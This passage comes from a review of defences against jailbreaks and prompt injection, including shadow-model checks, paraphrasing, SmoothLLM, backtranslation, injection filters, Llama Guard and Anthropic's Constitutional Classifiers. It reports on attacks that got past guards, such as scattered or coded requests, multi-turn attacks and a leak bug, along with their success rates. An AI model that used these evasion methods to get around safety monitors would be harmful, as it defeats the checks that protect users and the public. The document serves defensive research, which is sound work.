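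Parallel checking saves time but not computation. The shadow model still has to read every prompt, and the operator has to keep a second model in memory or pay for a second call. The target model can also waste computation by starting to answer prompts that the shadow model then blocks. Wu and colleagues suggested caching to reduce the number of shadow checks but left the cache's design to future work.

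### Attacks aimed at the shadow model

Wang, Wu and colleagues ran several tests in which the attack took account of the defence. In one, they ran three automated attacks against the whole system, including the shadow model, on four target models. The attacks succeeded 0% to 27% of the time against the direct version and 1% to 25% against the intent version. PAIR, one of the three, succeeded 22% of the time on GPT-3.5 with the direct version, compared with 7% when its prompts had been written for the target model alone.

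The researchers also tested Llama Guard 3 in the shadow role. Its average across the three attacks and four targets was 20%, compared with 17% for the direct version and 16% for the intent version. This suggests that much of the protection came from having a competent second check, whichever model performed it.

In a harder test on Llama 2 7B, each attack prompt had to fool both models. Three attacks succeeded against the direct version 32%, 15% and 11% of the time, and against the intent version 4%, 2% and 1% of the time. Two attacks that targeted only the shadow model fooled the tuned models at most 9% of the time, but fooled Llama Guard and LLM Self Defense 74% to 100% of the time. A prompt injection tool made the direct model output "No" on 21% of harmful prompts and the intent model on 17%.

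These are good results for 2024, but the researchers used existing attack tools with limited budgets. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested by designing attacks for each one and searching much longer. SelfDefend's rates are therefore better read as what a moderately determined attacker can achieve than as the most any attacker could.

### What the tests leave uncertain

Most of the attack success rates come from searching replies for refusal phrases, which can count a useless reply as a successful attack. The search can also miss real successes, because the phrase list for the GPT models and Claude included "Hello!", "OpenAI" and "illegal", which can also appear in replies that aren't refusals. The shadow models' own verdicts avoid this problem because each model either outputs "No" or doesn't, but these verdicts don't measure how many of the prompts that got through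 would have produced real harm.

Wang, Ji and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SelfDefend, later retested it with GPT-4o as the judge. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest harm score. With Llama 3 8B as the target, nine attacks succeeded 24% of the time on average without a guard, 16% with the direct version and 15% with the intent version. SelfDefend helped much less than the original figures for Llama 2 would suggest. Llama 3 already refused most of the attacks without a guard, and two of the nine attacks spread a request over several turns.

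Those two multi-turn attacks expose a gap in SelfDefend. X-Teaming, which adapts its messages as the conversation goes on, succeeded 91% of the time without a guard, 97% with the direct version and 94% with the intent version. The training data cannot have helped here, because it contained only opening messages. The other attack's success rate fell from 23% to 13% with the direct version and 15% with the intent version.

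SelfDefend also never examines the answer, so the shadow model can't catch a dangerous response to a prompt that looks innocent. In one failure that Wang, Wu and colleagues describe, the jailbreak had toned down the original request. The intent model summarised the new request correctly and classified it as harmless, while the direct model flagged it. Checking the answer would have provided more evidence.

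False alarms are more frequent on difficult prompts. AlpacaEval consists mostly of everyday questions that a sensible guard would not flag. Wang, Ji and colleagues also used 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. The direct version flagged 22% of them, the highest rate among the guards they tested.

All six target models in the original experiments date from 2023 or 2024, and the tuned shadow models are built on Llama 2, an old model. Stronger models should make better shadows, as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests. But a stronger target can also leave fewer successful attacks for a shadow to prevent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most resistant target in the study, had an average attack success rate of 12% without a shadow model, so even a perfect check could have lowered the rate by only 12 percentage points.

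### DoubtProbe: checking whether a prompt survives a rewrite

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DOUBTPROBE*, keep SelfDefend's parallel arrangement but add another kind of check. They reason that many jailbreaks hide a request in a complicated structure, such as code that assembles it from parts. A model that looks for harmful meaning may miss such a request, so DoubtProbe looks instead for information that disappears when a model tries to restate the prompt.

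One branch of the system makes three model calls in sequence:

1. A model turns the prompt into a structured summary, which lists the task, the apparent goal, each block of text or code, and any instructions for assembling something.
2. Another call rewrites the prompt from that summary alone, without seeing the original.
3. A third call compares the rewritten prompt with the original and blocks the request if important details have vanished.

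The rewriting model cannot restore what the summary left out. If two prompts differ in an important detail but have the same summary, no rewrite based only on that summary can reliably preserve the detail for both. DoubtProbe treats this loss as a warning sign, even if no model has identified the prompt's real request.

A semantic branch checks more directly whether the prompt is a request for help with something harmful, and the system blocks the prompt if either branch flags it. The paper describes the branches as running in parallel, but in the prompts it prints, the semantic check also receives the rewritten prompt, so it would have to wait for the other branch's first two calls.

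Yin and colleagues tested DoubtProbe and SelfDefend on Qwen2.5 72B and used GPT-4o to label whether the answers were harmful. On a sample of answers, GPT-4o's labels matched the majority verdict of three human experts 98% of the time.

| Defence | Average over nine attack sets | DAN prompts | Code-based attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 42.8% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
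| SelfDefend, direct | 14.5% | 39.2% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| SelfDefend, intent | 8.7% | 37.4% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| DoubtProbe | 3.3% | 24.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The two branches caught different attacks. With only the structural branch, code-based attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time but DAN prompts succeeded 42.3% of the time, almost as often as with no defence. With only the semantic branch, the rates were 8.7% and 32.6%. This fits the theory because DAN prompts are role-play written in fluent prose, which a model can summarise and rewrite without losing much.

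Adaptive attacks did better than the fixed prompts. Three automated attacks that could query the defended system succeeded 4%, 10% and 22% of the time. DoubtProbe also shares SelfDefend's main limitation, because it checks only the prompt, not the answer.

The low refusal rate may not hold for all ordinary use. Both benchmarks of harmless prompts contained fairly simple requests, and only about 85 of the 805 AlpacaEval instructions concern writing code. A summary of a long, harmless prompt with several files and many constraints could lose details, and the comparison step has instructions to block the prompt when that happens. In the same test, SelfDefend's direct version refused only 2% of prompts made with OR-Bench's method, far below the 22% that Wang, Ji and colleagues found. The two studies used different prompts and counted errors differently, so it remains unclear how often the design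 refuses awkward but legitimate questions.

DoubtProbe added 5.0% to the total response time, compared with 1.6% for SelfDefend's direct version and 6.7% for its intent version. These figures come from ten prompts, each run three times, and again measure the time to the returned response. In Yin and colleagues' procedure, the system releases nothing until the target model has finished its answer. A user who would normally start reading after a fraction of a second would have to wait for the full answer, and the total response time would reflect almost none of that extra wait.

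## Rewriting prompts and answers

DoubtProbe rewrites a prompt only to test it, and the target model still answers the original. Other defences give the target model the rewritten prompt instead. The simplest of these rewrite every prompt, which is meant to break any trick it contains while leaving ordinary requests intact. They don't check whether a prompt is an attack, so their typical mistake is to garble a request rather than refuse it.

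### Paraphrasing the prompt

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before it reached the target model. They borrowed the idea from image recognition, where a generative model can remove an attacker's tiny changes to a picture by rebuilding it. They tested the defense against GCG, a search procedure that adds a short string, usually gibberish, to a harmful request. A paraphrase is unlikely to reproduce such a string exactly.

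| Target model | Attack success: plain harmful request | With GCG string | With GCG string, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca 7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing cancelled the effect of the attack string, leaving a plain harmful request that the target model had to refuse by itself. Alpaca rarely refuses such requests, so it gained little from paraphrasing, and that gain came from GPT-3.5 sometimes declining to paraphrase a harmful prompt.

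Paraphrasing also made answers to ordinary requests worse, lowering AlpacaEval scores by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. The researchers also limited paraphrases to 100 tokens, too few for a long document or program. They suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags, so that a false alarm lowers the quality of the answer somewhat instead of causing a refusal.

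An attacker can also target the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as the paraphraser and optimised a prompt that made it return a ten-token attack string exactly. They needed the model's weights for this attack, and they expect it to be harder when the paraphraser is hidden.

They also tried a milder change, which keeps the text but splits its words into smaller tokens than usual. At the best setting, this reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. However, it also weakened the model's refusals, raising the success rate of plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%, perhaps because safety training had used normally split text.

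### Altered copies and a vote

SmoothLLM, from Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, relies on the same brittleness. The researchers found that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG string could reduce its success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. The defence can't know where such a string is, or whether there is one, so it alters the whole prompt:

1. The system makes *N* copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
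2. The target model answers every copy.
3. A check marks each answer as jailbroken (*J* = 1) or not (*J* = 0).
4. The system takes a majority vote and returns a randomly chosen answer from the winning side.

The vote goes to the jailbroken side only if

(1/*N*) Σ *J*ᵢ > ½

If one of five copies produces a jailbroken answer, the average is 0.2 and the system returns one of the other four answers. If three do, the average is 0.6 and the system returns one of those three. It doesn't withhold them, because the check may only look for refusal phrases. Such a check cannot distinguish a harmful answer from an ordinary one, so a system that withheld every answer it flagged would return only refusals and be useless.

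If each altered copy independently has probability *a* of defeating the attack, the chance that the vote comes out safe is

Σ C(*N*, *t*) *a*^*t* (1 − *a*)^(*N* − *t*)

where *t*, the number of safe answers, runs from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*, and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With five copies and *a* = 0.8, the chance is 94%, better than the 80% for a single copy. With *a* = 0.4, it is only 32%, worse than the 40% for a single copy. Voting helps when most altered copies defeat the attack and hurts when most do not.

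With eight or more copies of each prompt, Robey and colleagues' SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even two copies cut it to 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2, partly because a tied vote counts as safe. GCG strings optimised against an approximation of SmoothLLM did no better than ordinary ones. The defence was less reliable against PAIR, in which another model writes the jailbreak in ordinary prose. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate to nearly zero on GPT-3.5.

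Random typos also make harmless questions harder to answer. With 20 copies of each question and 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%, and Llama 2's from 76.7% to 70.3%. With more changes, the target model often replied that the question made no sense. SmoothLLM also has to produce 20 answers to show one, which explains its long delay in the SelfDefend comparison.

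*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that changing characters reduces accuracy too much and proposes altering the copies in ways that keep their meaning. But such changes can also preserve the meaning of a harmful request.

### Guessing the request from the answer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) give an example of this problem in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*. A PAIR prompt used a fictional role to request help with a theft. GPT-3.5's paraphrase changed most of the words but kept the role and the request, and the target model wrote the plan. The attack relied on its story, which is part of the meaning that a good paraphrase preserves.

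Their defence, backtranslation, starts from the target model's answer, which the attacker controls less directly than the prompt:

1. The target model answers the prompt. If it refuses, the system returns a stock refusal.
2. Otherwise, a second model sees only the answer and guesses what request could have produced it. If several requests are plausible, it gives the most harmful one.
3. The target model responds to the guessed request.
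4. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too. If not, the user gets the original answer unchanged.

In the theft example, the second model guessed a plain request to steal, which the target model refused.

A bad guess can make the system refuse a harmless prompt. To reduce this risk, the system first checks how likely the target model would have been to give the same answer to the guessed request. If *O*₁ … *O*ₙ are the first *n* tokens of the answer and *S*′ is the guess, it calculates

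*l* = (1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*O*ᵢ | *S*′, *O*₁ … *O*ᵢ₋₁)

If *l* is below a threshold, the guess doesn't fit the answer, so the system ignores it and returns the original answer.

The researchers compared the three defences on 50 harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna 13B. AutoDAN, one of the attacks, evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm.

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrasing | SmoothLLM | Backtranslation |
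|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | 96% | 70% | 76% | 4% |
| PAIR, aimed at the target model alone | 92% | 20% | 24% | 6% |
| PAIR, aimed at the defended system | 92% | 96% | 98% | 44% |

Paraphrasing and SmoothLLM both worked well against GCG and poorly against AutoDAN. They also stopped most PAIR prompts written against the undefended model, so attacks in ordinary prose can also fail when their wording changes. But neither defence helped when PAIR could query the defended system and revise its prompts. PAIR then succeeded on 98% of requests against SmoothLLM, only three requests more than with no defence. That difference may be due to chance, although the voting formula does predict that SmoothLLM makes attacks more successful when most altered copies still work.

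Backtranslation did better in every row, but these rates probably understate how often harmful answers got through. GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the answer scored 10, so a 9 counted as a successful defence.

Backtranslation either returns the original answer or refuses, so any harm to ordinary use comes from over-refusal. On MT-Bench, a test with 80 harmless prompts, it lowered Vicuna's average quality score from 6.80 to 6.34 out of 10, and to 6.11 without the check on the guess. Paraphrasing lowered the score to 6.69 and SmoothLLM to 5.89. Backtranslation also raised the average time per prompt from 42 to 87 seconds on the researchers' hardware. Reading only the first 20 tokens of the second response reduced this to 50 seconds, since those tokens usually show whether the response is a refusal.

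Like paraphrasing, backtranslation relies on the target model to refuse harmful requests that are plainly worded. Wang, Bai and colleagues also warn that it may fail when the answer is in a cipher that the guessing model cannot decode.

### A second model that corrects the answer

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate, often smaller model to rewrite the target model's answers so that they are more helpful, harmless and honest. The user sees only the rewritten version. The method doesn't depend on the target model's refusals. The rewriting model also needs no access to the target model's weights, so an operator can train it once and attach it to many models.

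The training data consisted of 50,000 examples, each with a question *x*, an original answer *y*ₒ and a corrected answer *y*𝒸. Several open-weight models wrote the original answers to about 27,000 different questions. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators then revised them according to written principles and left acceptable answers as they were. Training minimises

−E[log *μ*(*y*𝒸 | *y*ₒ, *x*)]

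where *μ* is the probability that the corrector assigns to the corrected answer and E is the average over the examples. The researchers first trained the corrector to copy answers unchanged, then to correct them. This warm-up improved the results, probably because most of a good correction is copying. Ji and colleagues argue that correcting an answer is easier than writing one, so a small model can improve the work of a much larger one.

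They tested correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 11 target models. GPT-4 and human annotators compared each corrected answer with the original, and the score was

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws)

If the corrected answer is less harmful in 50 of 100 comparisons, more harmful in 30 and equal in 20, the score is 20%. The paper calls this a 20% improvement in harmlessness, but it does not mean that 20% fewer answers are harmful.

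The 7B corrector scored 23.8% for harmlessness on average across two sets of harmful questions. On the two sets, it scored 47% and 71% with Alpaca 7B, which had no safety training, but only 2% and 4% with Llama 2 70B, whose answers were already fairly safe. With GPT-4, it scored 26% and 28%. The abstract also reports a 68.9% gain in helpfulness, but this comes from tests of empathetic conversation and dialogue summaries. On the two sets of harmful questions, the helpfulness gain averaged 21.9%.

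These results are weak evidence about jailbreaks, because the test questions were harmful requests without an added attack, and a net preference score is not an attack success rate. The corrector also reads the user's prompt, so a jailbreak can act on it directly. Its training to be helpful is another risk. Ji and colleagues count it as a success that the corrector adds information to overcautious answers, but it could also undo a correct refusal by adding the information that was withheld.

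The user also has to wait for two models to each write a full answer, one after the other. *Stream Aligner* (2025) describes a successor that works one sentence at a time. It copies good sentences and rewrites the others, and the target model continues from the corrected text. A system could therefore start showing the answer sooner, and an early correction could steer the rest of the answer.

### Deleting instructions planted in documents

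Rewriting is better suited to defending against prompt injection than against jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the harmful request is what the user wants, so removing it leaves nothing useful to answer. An instruction planted in a document is separate from the user's task, so a system can delete it and still finish the task. Blocking the whole document would let an attacker stop the work just by planting an instruction.

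*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary chat model as the guard. It prompts this model to say whether a piece of outside data contains an injected prompt and, if so, to quote it. A program then searches the data for the quoted words, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes the passage before the target model reads the data.

The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and email while reading data that may contain planted instructions. GPT-4.1 was the target model throughout. They counted an attack as successful if any of four versions of the injection worked.

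| Guard model | Clean data flagged | Injections missed | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 72.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 76.4% |

With the three newer guards, the agent completed more of its users' tasks under attack than it did without a guard. GPT-4.1 is another example of a model that can detect attacks it would otherwise follow. It followed more than half of the injections as an agent but detected nearly all of them as a guard.

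Small guard models did much worse. Qwen3 0.6B flagged 63% of clean data when it answered immediately, and missed 76% of injections when it reasoned first. The 32B version was nearly as good as GPT-4.1. Injections from an automated search for ways past PromptArmor succeeded 0.3% of the time. Without a guard, they worked 37% of the time, compared with 70% for an earlier set written for the unguarded agent. The search seems to have found injections that were weaker overall, so a better search might succeed more often.

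In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained DataFilter, a smaller model based on Llama 3.1 8B. It reads the user's instruction and the outside data, then writes out the data without the injection. It needs the user's instruction because not every command in a document is an attack. A filter that deleted every command would, for example, delete the to-do list in an email.

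The researchers built the training examples from 19,000 ordinary instructions that came with data. They inserted an instruction from one example into the data of another and used the original data as the correct output. If *u* is the user's instruction, *x* the data with the injection and *x*′ the clean data, training minimises

−log *p*(*x*′ | *u*, *x*)

They also included every example without an injection, to teach the filter to leave clean data alone. Early versions sometimes invented an ending for the text after deleting an injection, so the researchers cut some training texts short to teach the filter to stop where the clean data stopped. When a tool returns structured data, the system filters each field separately to avoid breaking the format.

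Wang, Chen and colleagues tested both defences on three benchmarks and took the most successful attack on each. On average, DataFilter reduced the attack success rate from over 40% to 2.2% and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 1.0 percentage point. PromptArmor reduced the attack success rate to 5.9% and lowered performance by 4.1 points. The gap between the two defences is uncertain, because the researchers had to rebuild PromptArmor from its description and changed its prompt.

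They did not test attacks optimised against the filter, and they acknowledge that the most sophisticated attacks may break it. Even a simple injection could be hard to remove if the user has asked the agent to carry out a to-do list, since a planted task may look like any other item.

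## Trained classifiers: Llama Guard and Constitutional Classifiers

DataFilter is trained to rewrite text, while a classifier has the simpler task of labeling text as harmful or harmless so that the system can block whatever is flagged. An ordinary chat model can do this when prompted, but training lets the developer set the boundary between harmful and harmless text more precisely and use a smaller, cheaper model.

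### Llama Guard

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard that Meta made by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B. Existing tools for moderating online content had fixed policies and did not distinguish between a user's question and a model's answer, and outsiders could not retrain them.

Llama Guard receives an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's, a list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, the categories it violates. The probability of the first output token serves as its score. Meta's own list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and other criminal planning.

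The researchers built their dataset from opening messages in the Anthropic conversations that SelfDefend's developers also used. A Llama model wrote both cooperative answers and refusals, and Meta's in-house experts labelled the messages and responses. Three quarters of the 13,997 resulting examples were used for training. Some categories were very small; only 89 prompts were about self-harm.

The researchers also wanted the guard to follow whatever list of categories it was given. In some training examples, they deleted every category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe". An operator can therefore write a different list without retraining the guard.

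Inan and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, across all thresholds. A perfect guard scores 1. On Meta's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for answers, compared with 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation tool. But the test examples came from the same source and labellers as Llama Guard's training examples, while OpenAI had built its tool for a different policy. On OpenAI's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's tool 0.856. Llama Guard's score rose to 0.872 when its prompt included a few examples for each category. Both tools did worse on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations that neither developer had used for training, where Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's tool 0.588.

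These tests didn't measure resistance to attack or how many of the harmful prompts a target model would have answered. The researchers warned that prompt injection might fool the guard, and that the guard might do poorly in languages other than English, the only language in its fine-tuning data.

Meta built later versions of Llama Guard on newer Llama models. Llama Guard 3 Vision (2024) also classifies conversations about images. In the SelfDefend comparison, each new version let through fewer attack prompts than the one before.

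### Training data from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers keep the same basic pattern but rely much less on human labelling. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks in the field of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field.

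The researchers give an illustrative calculation to explain this focus. Imagine a process with 50 steps, where a non-expert has a 95% chance of completing each step with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with a partial one. With full answers throughout, the chance of completing all 50 steps is about 8%. If a guard reduces 40% of the answers to partial ones, the average chance per step falls to

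0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

and the chance of completing all 50 falls to about 2 in a million. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because it assumes that one failed step ends the whole attempt. A real attacker could ask again.

The "constitution" is a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. Acquiring restricted chemicals is on the harmful list, for example, and explaining the properties of household chemicals is on the harmless one. The researchers turned the list into training data as follows:

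1. A model without safety training writes requests that cover the categories, then answers them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Automated tools translate and paraphrase the texts or restyle them as known kinds of jailbreak.
4. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
5. The researchers add ordinary harmless text, so that the classifiers learn to leave it alone.

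If a new danger appears, the developer can change the list and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand. The harmless categories also matter, because the classifiers were less robust without them when the researchers kept false positives low.

### Scoring an answer as it is produced

The first generation used two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the prompt, and the output classifier reads only the answer. The input classifier was also trained to block prompts in which the user tries to agree on a code with the target model, because a coded answer might get past the output classifier.

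LLM Self Defense and STShield can judge an answer only when it is complete. Anthropic's output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there, so users can read harmless answers as they appear.

Let *y* be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let *p*ₜ be the prediction after *t* tokens. Training minimises

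*λL* − Σₜ [*y* log *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*ₜ)]

The sum penalises wrong predictions at every point in the answer. *L* is the usual next-token prediction loss, which stabilises training, and *λ* sets its weight.

A single high score ends the answer, so what matters in use is the highest score so far. Training on that alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the model. The researchers therefore changed the prediction gradually during training. If *s*ₜ is the classifier's score at token *t*,

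*p*ₜ = (1 − *ω*)*s*ₜ + *ω* max(*s*₁ … *s*ₜ)

where *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

The classifier might still stop an answer too late. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, and the system blocked 96.7% of them. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, the part the user would already have seen was harmful.

### Three thousand hours of attacks

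The researchers tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. They invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. They told the participants how the system was built. An answer counted if an automated grader found that it had at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

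The often-quoted figure of 3,000 hours is a cautious estimate from usage logs and participants' own reports. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When the grader required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, the best report had answers to five questions, and the best participant had answers to six across all their reports. One report that had seemed to succeed completely relied on a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

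The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a guard lenient enough for users to tolerate could resist the same effort to break it.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system. The attack success rate was 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. On these prompts, the guards reduced the rate much more than the target model's safety training did. The rates were low even without guards because many participants had softened the questions to get them past the classifiers, sometimes changing what they asked.

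### A usable version and a public test

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with more harmless categories and more varied training data. This version covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. This rise was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A guard that covered more topics probably refused more harmless requests. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list of weapons topics, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

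The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the target model. Sharma and colleagues based this estimate on Anthropic's prices and on an average input of 19,323 tokens and an average answer of 607. Both classifiers cost the same per token, so reading the input accounted for nearly all the extra cost. They also assumed that the output classifier reads each answer once, when it is complete.

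The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, not on this version. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that participants, unlike real attackers, had an automated grader to check whether an answer was good enough, and that the company left the classifiers unchanged throughout. On a live service, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update the classifiers when someone found a weakness.

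### Judging the answer with its conversation

The second generation began with further attacks on the first. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified two weaknesses. Some attacks hid a harmful request from the input classifier by scattering it through a longer, harmless text. Others made the target model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only when read with the prompt, which the output classifier never saw.

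Such tricks can also make the target model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The large difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce capability less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and then keeps judging the answer, together with the conversation, as the target model writes it. To compare it with a rebuilt first-generation system, they paid people to attack both. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

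Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. The rate per attempt fell by more than half, but with so few successes the difference could be due to chance. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much. The computation required rose by 50%, because a larger classifier now had to read the answers.

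### A cheap first stage

A cascade reduces the cost by running a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap one finds suspicious. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per request, the second costs *c*₂, and the first sends on a share *e* of requests, the expected cost per request is

*c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂

Suppose a hypothetical service receives 100,000 requests, 50 of them harmful. The first stage uses 1 unit of compute per request and flags 98% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. The second uses 20 units per request and flags about 96% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

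| Stage | Requests read | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000 | 49 | 4,998 | 100,000 |
| Second | 5,047 | 47 | 50 | 100,940 |

The cascade uses about 2 units of compute per request, a tenth of what running the second stage on every request would use. It catches 47 of the 50 harmful requests and refuses 50 harmless ones. The first stage alone would have refused nearly 5,000 harmless requests, but in the cascade its false alarms only trigger a second check.

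Saving compute this way lowers recall, because the second stage can't catch a request that the first has passed, so an attacker only has to fool one of them. The 1% is also optimistic, since the harmless requests that reach the second stage are the ones that look most suspicious. Fast filters also have a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can construct a model with harmful prompts that no filter can tell from harmless ones if the filter runs much faster than the model and lacks full access to its internals. The proof assumes that cryptographic puzzles with a guaranteed minimum solving time exist and that harmless prompts are varied enough.

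Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of this reduction came from other improvements, since the newer second-stage classifier alone already used three times less.

Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as for the single-exchange classifier. None of the jailbreaks in the reward programme obtained answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. However, expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

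### Activation probes

A cascade still has to run its first stage even if it sends almost nothing to the second. In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage accounted for about 77% of the compute. Using an activation probe as the first stage nearly eliminates this compute, because the probe reads activations that the target model has already computed. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the target model's size.

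The probe in the second generation multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If *a*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, from all layers of the network, the score is

*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

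They made two changes to the usual training. The first was to average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a flag. The second deals with the labels, which apply to a whole exchange even though its opening may be harmless. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50%. The researchers instead weighted the error at each token by

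exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z̄*ᵢ)

where *z̄* is the averaged score. Tokens at which the probe sees no harm then count for little, while a confident false alarm counts heavily.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. With activations from every layer, the attack success rate was about 1.4%, nearly as low as with a separate classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and classifier tended to make different mistakes.

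### The final system

In the final system, a probe reads every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious ones to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both scores:

*z* = 0.55 *z*ₚᵣₒᵦₑ + 0.45 *z*꜀ₗₐₛₛᵢfᵢₑᵣ

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. With an invented threshold of 0, the answer would continue, even though the probe's score alone is above the threshold.

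Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on live traffic for a month without letting it affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. They also had people spend an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. The table compares it with the earlier designs.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
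|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
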